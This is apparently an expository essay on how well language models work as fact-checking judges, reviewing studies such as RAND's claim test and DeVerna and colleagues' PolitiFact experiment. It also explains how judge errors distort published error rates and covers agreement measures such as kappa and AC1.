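Overall accuracy was between 48% and 54%, according to RAND's summary of the results. *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, an article that ChatGPT wrote for the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, gives more detail. It is a weak source, though its range for overall accuracy matches RAND's. It reports accuracy of 48% with ordinary retrieval, 54% with GraphRAG (retrieval that uses a map of how the people, places and ideas in the documents are connected) and 53% when the model received the whole text. It also reports that accuracy rose to 75–80% when the researchers merged the categories into true and false, a figure that RAND's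 summary doesn't include.

The test had 240 claims from 14 reports, according to the same article, so each percentage has a standard error of about three points. The gap between ordinary retrieval and the whole text amounts to 12 claims and could well be due to chance. The more useful result is that a model given the whole report still got 47% of the claims wrong. Those errors can't have come from failing to find the right document, which was the main cause of errors in the audit of news chatbots. The model must have misread the text, overlooked something in it, or judged the category differently from the experts.

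If the figures for true and false are right, about half of the misplaced claims were still on the correct side. In one near miss, a claim about teachers' stress listed several outcomes and said that all of them had shown a statistically significant increase. An expert classed it as partly true because the report didn't describe one of them, difficulty coping, as significant. GraphRAG classed it as true. The claim broadened the report's conclusion, which is one of the most common forms of embellishment, and a judge that accepts such claims will undercount embellishment in other models' answers.

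The experts may also have rated claims inconsistently. In the invented example, the report strictly speaking contradicts the claim about all three cities, so one expert might choose "contradicted" where another chose "partly true". According to Pascal's article, 16 experts validated the claims, but RAND didn't have them rate the same claims independently. We therefore don't know what score a second expert would get, and 54% might be closer to human performance than it looks.

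OpenAI's o3 also did poorly at drafting claims for the test. Many were superficial or fell into the same few categories, and the experts had to rewrite or replace them. Even the final set had only 17 claims of high difficulty. Abdurahaman and colleagues describe the systems as baseline configurations and recommend trying newer reasoning models.

### Predicting PolitiFact's ratings

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates claims as "True", "Mostly true", "Half true", "Mostly false", "False" or "Pants on fire". In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to predict PolitiFact's ratings of 6,137 claims from 2007 to 2024. Each model received the claim and the name of whoever made it, and could reply that it didn't have enough information instead of giving a rating.

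The main score is macro F1. For each rating, precision is the share of the model's uses of that rating that match PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model also rated that way. F1 combines the two, and macro F1 is the plain average of the six F1 scores, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. This matters because PolitiFact rated 31% of these claims "False", so a program that always answered "False" would be right more often than GPT-4o (31% versus 27%). But it would score zero on the other five ratings, so its macro F1 would be only 0.08, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4o.

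The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, choosing the six most similar to each claim.

| Model | Claim only | With web search | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | – | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 |
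| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 | – | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 |

The best score was 0.92, for GPT-4o with both web search and the summaries. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center describes a rise from 0.27 to 0.90 as the best result, but those are o3-mini's scores.

Models that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average than comparable models that don't. Web search nearly tripled GPT-4o's score and more than doubled GPT-4o mini's, a much larger effect than the paper's phrase "only moderate gains" suggests. Search didn't help Gemini, but Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so it may hardly have used the search results.

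The average improvement of 233% from the summaries can mislead, because the same gain is a larger percentage of a lower starting score. Llama 3.2 11B improved by as much as 351% but still reached a score of only 0.66, while GPT-4o with web search improved by 21% and reached 0.92.

### Did the summaries give away the answer?

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and the six summaries included the right one for 98% of the claims, so the model mostly had to recognise which summary matched the claim and copy its rating.

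This makes 0.90 a poor measure of whether a model can weigh evidence. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by how they reason about it. Their experiment can't show that, because PolitiFact's journalists had already done the reasoning. Removing the verdicts wouldn't fix this, because GPT-3.5 had seen them when it wrote the summaries and had been told to focus on the article's main conclusion. A better test would supply only the evidence the journalists used, such as the statistics and the full speech.

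Web search had a similar problem. Without the summaries, GPT-4o Search linked to PolitiFact's article on the same claim in 46% of its answers. Finding a published fact check is useful to a reader, but a claim that a chatbot has just invented won't have one.

GPT-4o matched PolitiFact on only 86% of the claims, although the answer was in its prompt for 98%. When it chose a rating it was nearly always right, so it probably failed mostly by replying that it didn't have enough information. The models were bad at judging when to give that reply. They sometimes gave it when the right summary was in the prompt, and often gave a rating when it wasn't.

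The small models' results are more worrying for other studies. Llama 3.2 11B matched PolitiFact's verdict on only 66% of the claims even when it was given the verdict, and a Llama model of similar size judged the gov.uk answers. That judge's task was different and perhaps easier, but a small model evidently can't be relied on to use the information in its reference.

### Is a neighbouring rating an error?

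Macro F1 treats every wrong rating alike. If PolitiFact rates a claim "Half true", a model loses as much for answering "Mostly false" as for answering "Pants on fire".

Some of these distinctions have little to do with truth. PolitiFact's "Pants on fire" means that a claim is false and also ridiculous. GPT-4o with search and summaries correctly rated between 93% and 98% of the claims in each of the other five groups, but only 64% of the "Pants on fire" claims. About 300 of its roughly 500 wrong answers were on "Pants on fire" claims. It probably rated most of those 300 "False", which is correct for someone who wants to know whether to believe the claim.

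Claims in the middle of the scale are harder to judge. The models' instructions define a "Half true" claim as one that is partly accurate but leaves out important details, and a "Mostly false" claim as one that contains some truth but ignores critical facts. Former vice president Mike Pence once said that American abortion law had more in common with China's and North Korea's than with western Europe's. PolitiFact rated this "Mostly false", but a careful person could read the same article and choose "Half true". The study didn't have a second group of fact-checkers rate the claims, so it has no human score to compare with the models'.

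Merging the ratings into true and false makes the task much easier. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time when it only had to separate true claims from false ones. On the full six-rating scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% for "True" claims to 47% for "Mostly true" ones. But merging hides where the model sets the boundary between true and false, and claims that exaggerate a real finding fall close to that boundary. Keeping the six ratings and reporting how many steps the model was off on average would be more informative.

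### Judges that are too suspicious or too cautious

The models that DeVerna and colleagues tested are now old. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used a newer one, GPT-5.4 mini, to rate how misleading claims checked by PolitiFact were. At the cut-off the researchers chose, it recognised 92% of the false or mostly false claims but only 52% of the true or mostly true ones. Its overall accuracy was about 89%, but 91% of the claims were false or mostly false, so labelling every claim false would have been slightly more accurate. The full-sized GPT-5.4 did slightly better than the mini version.

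Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that sound doubtful, so GPT-5.4 mini would presumably accept a larger share of the true statements in an ordinary chatbot answer. Still, a model can catch most false claims just because it tends to rate any claim as false.

*LiveFact* (2026) found excessive caution instead. GPT-5.2 received evidence that contradicted 1,390 fake claims. It labelled 83.2% of them fake and three real, and most of its other answers avoided a definite verdict. A judge's measured accuracy therefore depends on how a study counts uncertain verdicts. GPT-5.2 caught 99.8% of the fake claims if "unclear" counts as false, but 83.2% if "unclear" counts as true, as in Forum AI's news test.

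### What judge errors do to a published rate

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's claims are false. The judge catches 80% of the false claims but also wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are false and the judge flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 true claims. With 135 claims flagged, the measured error rate is 13.5%, nearly three times the true rate. About 70% of the flagged claims are true.

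Let *f* be the true share of false claims, *s* the share of false claims that the judge catches (its sensitivity) and *a* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags (its false-alarm rate). The measured rate *m* is:

*m* = *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *a*

With the same judge, other true rates would give these results:

| True error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10.7% |
| 5% | 13.5% |
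| 10% | 17.0% |
| 20% | 24.0% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 45.0% |

This judge overstates low error rates and understates high ones, so chatbots look more alike than they are. A developer who cut a chatbot's error rate from 10% to 5% would see the measured rate fall only from 17% to 13.5%.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a case where one item in 1,000 breaks a platform's rules. Even if a model wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the other items, about half of the items it flags break no rules.

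False alarms also matter more in long answers. Suppose a study counts an answer as wrong when the judge flags any of its claims. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of true claims will then flag about 26% of thirty-claim answers in which everything is true (1 − 0.99^30). A judge that wrongly flags 10% will flag about 96% of them.

A very low published rate therefore shows that the judge rarely flags true claims. Forum AI's judge rejected 0.85% of GPT-5.5's claims, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.85% of the true ones. It could still have missed many false claims. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, and found that it recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of fault that people had identified. If a judge like that reports faults in 10% of cases, the true figure could be between 29% and 56%, and if it reports none, there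 may still be many.

High published rates may partly reflect the checker's own mistakes. *GauntletScore* (2026), which presents a new automatic checker, quotes a leaderboard by the company Vectara that measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise a document. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, and the much older GPT-4.1 had 5.6%. If the leaderboard's checker wrongly flagged 3% of faithful summaries, those mistakes would account for about half of GPT-4.1's rate but a much smaller share of the 19.2%.

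### Correcting the rate

If a study knows its judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

*f* = (*m* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

In the example, this gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is correct. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in this form for the failure rates of AI models.

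*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction when comparing human and AI reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. On a sample with known answers, it recognised 87.1% of the matches and wrongly reported a match for 3.2% of the other pairs. With these error rates, the correction lowers a measured match rate of 5% to about 2% but leaves a measured rate of 20% unchanged.

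People have to label a sample of claims to measure how often the judge is wrong, and this leaves the corrected estimate uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for that uncertainty. Suppose people label 100 false claims and 100 true ones, and the judge's error rates on them match those in the example. The corrected estimate is 5%, but its 95% interval runs from 0% to about 13%, even if the judge has graded a million claims. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because 10 false alarms in 100 true claims give only a rough estimate of that rate, and almost all the claims the judge grades are true.

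If the same people had graded 200 randomly chosen claims from the chatbot, the interval would have been about 2% to 8%. A mediocre judge is therefore worse than no judge when errors are rare, at least with this correction. Lee and colleagues found something similar with real data when they tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Using the human labels directly was more precise than correcting any of the judges. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough that correcting its judgments was more precise than using the human labels alone.

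The correction can even give impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checked whether recommended products and films were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, people had labelled only three missing items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

That study also shows that a judge can be wrong about many items and still get the overall rate almost right, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Its judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which changed the rate by only four percentage points. A judge like this is accurate enough to estimate an average, but not to identify which sentences a user should distrust.

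### Comparing models with the same judge

Many researchers care more about which chatbot is best than about the exact rates. If the judge made the same kinds of mistakes with every chatbot, its ranking would usually be right. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows what happens when the judge makes different kinds of mistakes with different chatbots.

Suppose that two chatbots both make false claims 5% of the time, but the second one's writing style leads the judge to wrongly flag only 6% of its true claims, compared with 10% of the first one's. The judge would then flag 13.5% of the first chatbot's claims and 9.7% of the second's. If the researchers measured the judge's errors only on the first chatbot and applied the same correction to both, the corrected rates would be 5% for the first and slightly less than zero for the second, so they would conclude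 that the second chatbot makes no false claims.

Fiedler found such differences in practice. He measured a judge's quality with Youden's *J*, which is the share of acceptable answers the judge classifies correctly, plus the share of bad answers it classifies correctly, minus 1. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1 and a random one has 0. When Gemma 4 31B judged answers to mathematics questions, its *J* was 0.64 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.67 for those by Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, it was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5. In one comparison, a correction that used the same calibration for both models ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

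The remedy is to have people check some answers from every model in the comparison. Researchers can then start from the error rate people found in each model's sample and use the judge only to adjust for differences between that sample and the model's other answers. This method, called PPI++, performed much better in Fiedler's simulations. Checking a separate sample for each model would also help show whether the GPT-5.5 judge contributed to GPT-5.5's lead in the news test.

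### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

Studies usually try to show that a model judge or human grader is reliable by reporting how often two graders agree. Raw agreement, the share of items they graded alike, can be high by chance, because two graders who pass almost everything will agree on almost every item even if they read none of them.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement to expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

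It estimates chance agreement from how often each grader uses each grade. In both cases below, two graders mark 100 claims, disagree about 10 of them, and each pass the same number.

| | Half the claims pass | Nearly all the claims pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the claim | 45 | 90 |
| Both fail the claim | 45 | 0 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement under kappa | 50% | 90.5% |
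| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the second case each grader passes 95 claims, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. The graders agree on 90% of claims, so kappa is slightly negative.

This also happens in real studies. DeVerna and colleagues had two people check 100 of the summaries for faithfulness. One marked all 100 as faithful, and the other marked 97 as faithful and found minor inaccuracies in three. They agreed on 97%, but chance agreement is also 97% (1.00 × 0.97), so kappa is exactly zero. That doesn't mean the summaries are unreliable or that the graders were guessing.

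AC1, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet, estimates chance agreement differently. With two grades, if *p* is the average share of items that the graders pass, chance agreement is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*). This is small when nearly everything passes, because graders who pass nearly everything are assumed to have good reason. In the second case above, chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89. For the 100 summaries, AC1 is 0.97.

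AC1 can make graders look more reliable than they are, though. In the second case, the graders were supposed to find errors, and they didn't agree on a single one. Kappa correctly indicated a problem there, even if its value is hard to interpret. The simplest solution is to publish the four counts, or at least how many of the failures found by one grader were also found by the other. For the summaries, that would be none out of three, and three failures are too few to show whether these two people could recognise an unfaithful summary.

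### Human and model graders on long texts

People grading long answers have to decide what counts as a claim, how strictly to read it and whether an omission matters, which probably explains why agreement varies so much between studies. The two people who looked for three specific changes in research summaries agreed far more than Forum AI's experts did about whether claims in news answers were true, which suggests that a narrow question improves agreement more than expertise does.

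Agreement is lower still when people choose what to criticise. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, two human reviewers of the same scientific paper made similar points in only about 5% to 8% of comparisons. The rate was also in that range for a human and an AI reviewer, but about 20% for two AI reviewers. These figures are before the correction for GPT-5.4's errors, which would make the contrast larger. They suggest that one person who reads an answer without a checklist will miss much of what another would find, although peer review differs from grading a chatbot because a paper may have dozens of faults and nobody lists them all.

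The 20% figure is also a reason for caution about panels of models. If AI reviewers notice the same things, they probably overlook the same things, so agreement among three model judges is weaker evidence than agreement among three people.

A model can also reach the same verdict as a person for different reasons. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compared how people and models reasoned when fact-checking scientific claims. The models' reasoning matched the human reasoning in 19% of cases for GPT-5, 12% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 10% for Qwen3-32B. Yet the study accepted at least 80% of each model's reasoning as valid, so a mismatch usually didn't mean that the model was wrong. The models also agreed only moderately with one another on which fallacy lay behind a claim, with a kappa of 0.51 between GPT-5 and Qwen and 0.47 between GPT-5 and Claude.

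Human grades are less independent than they seem if the graders see a model's verdict first. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which may have biased people towards it. In the test of voting information before the 2026 midterms, a model likewise flagged possible faults before the analysts chose a grade. The flags probably helped the analysts find errors they would have missed, but could also have led them to pass answers the model had not flagged. Having some analysts grade a sample without the flags would show how large the effect was.
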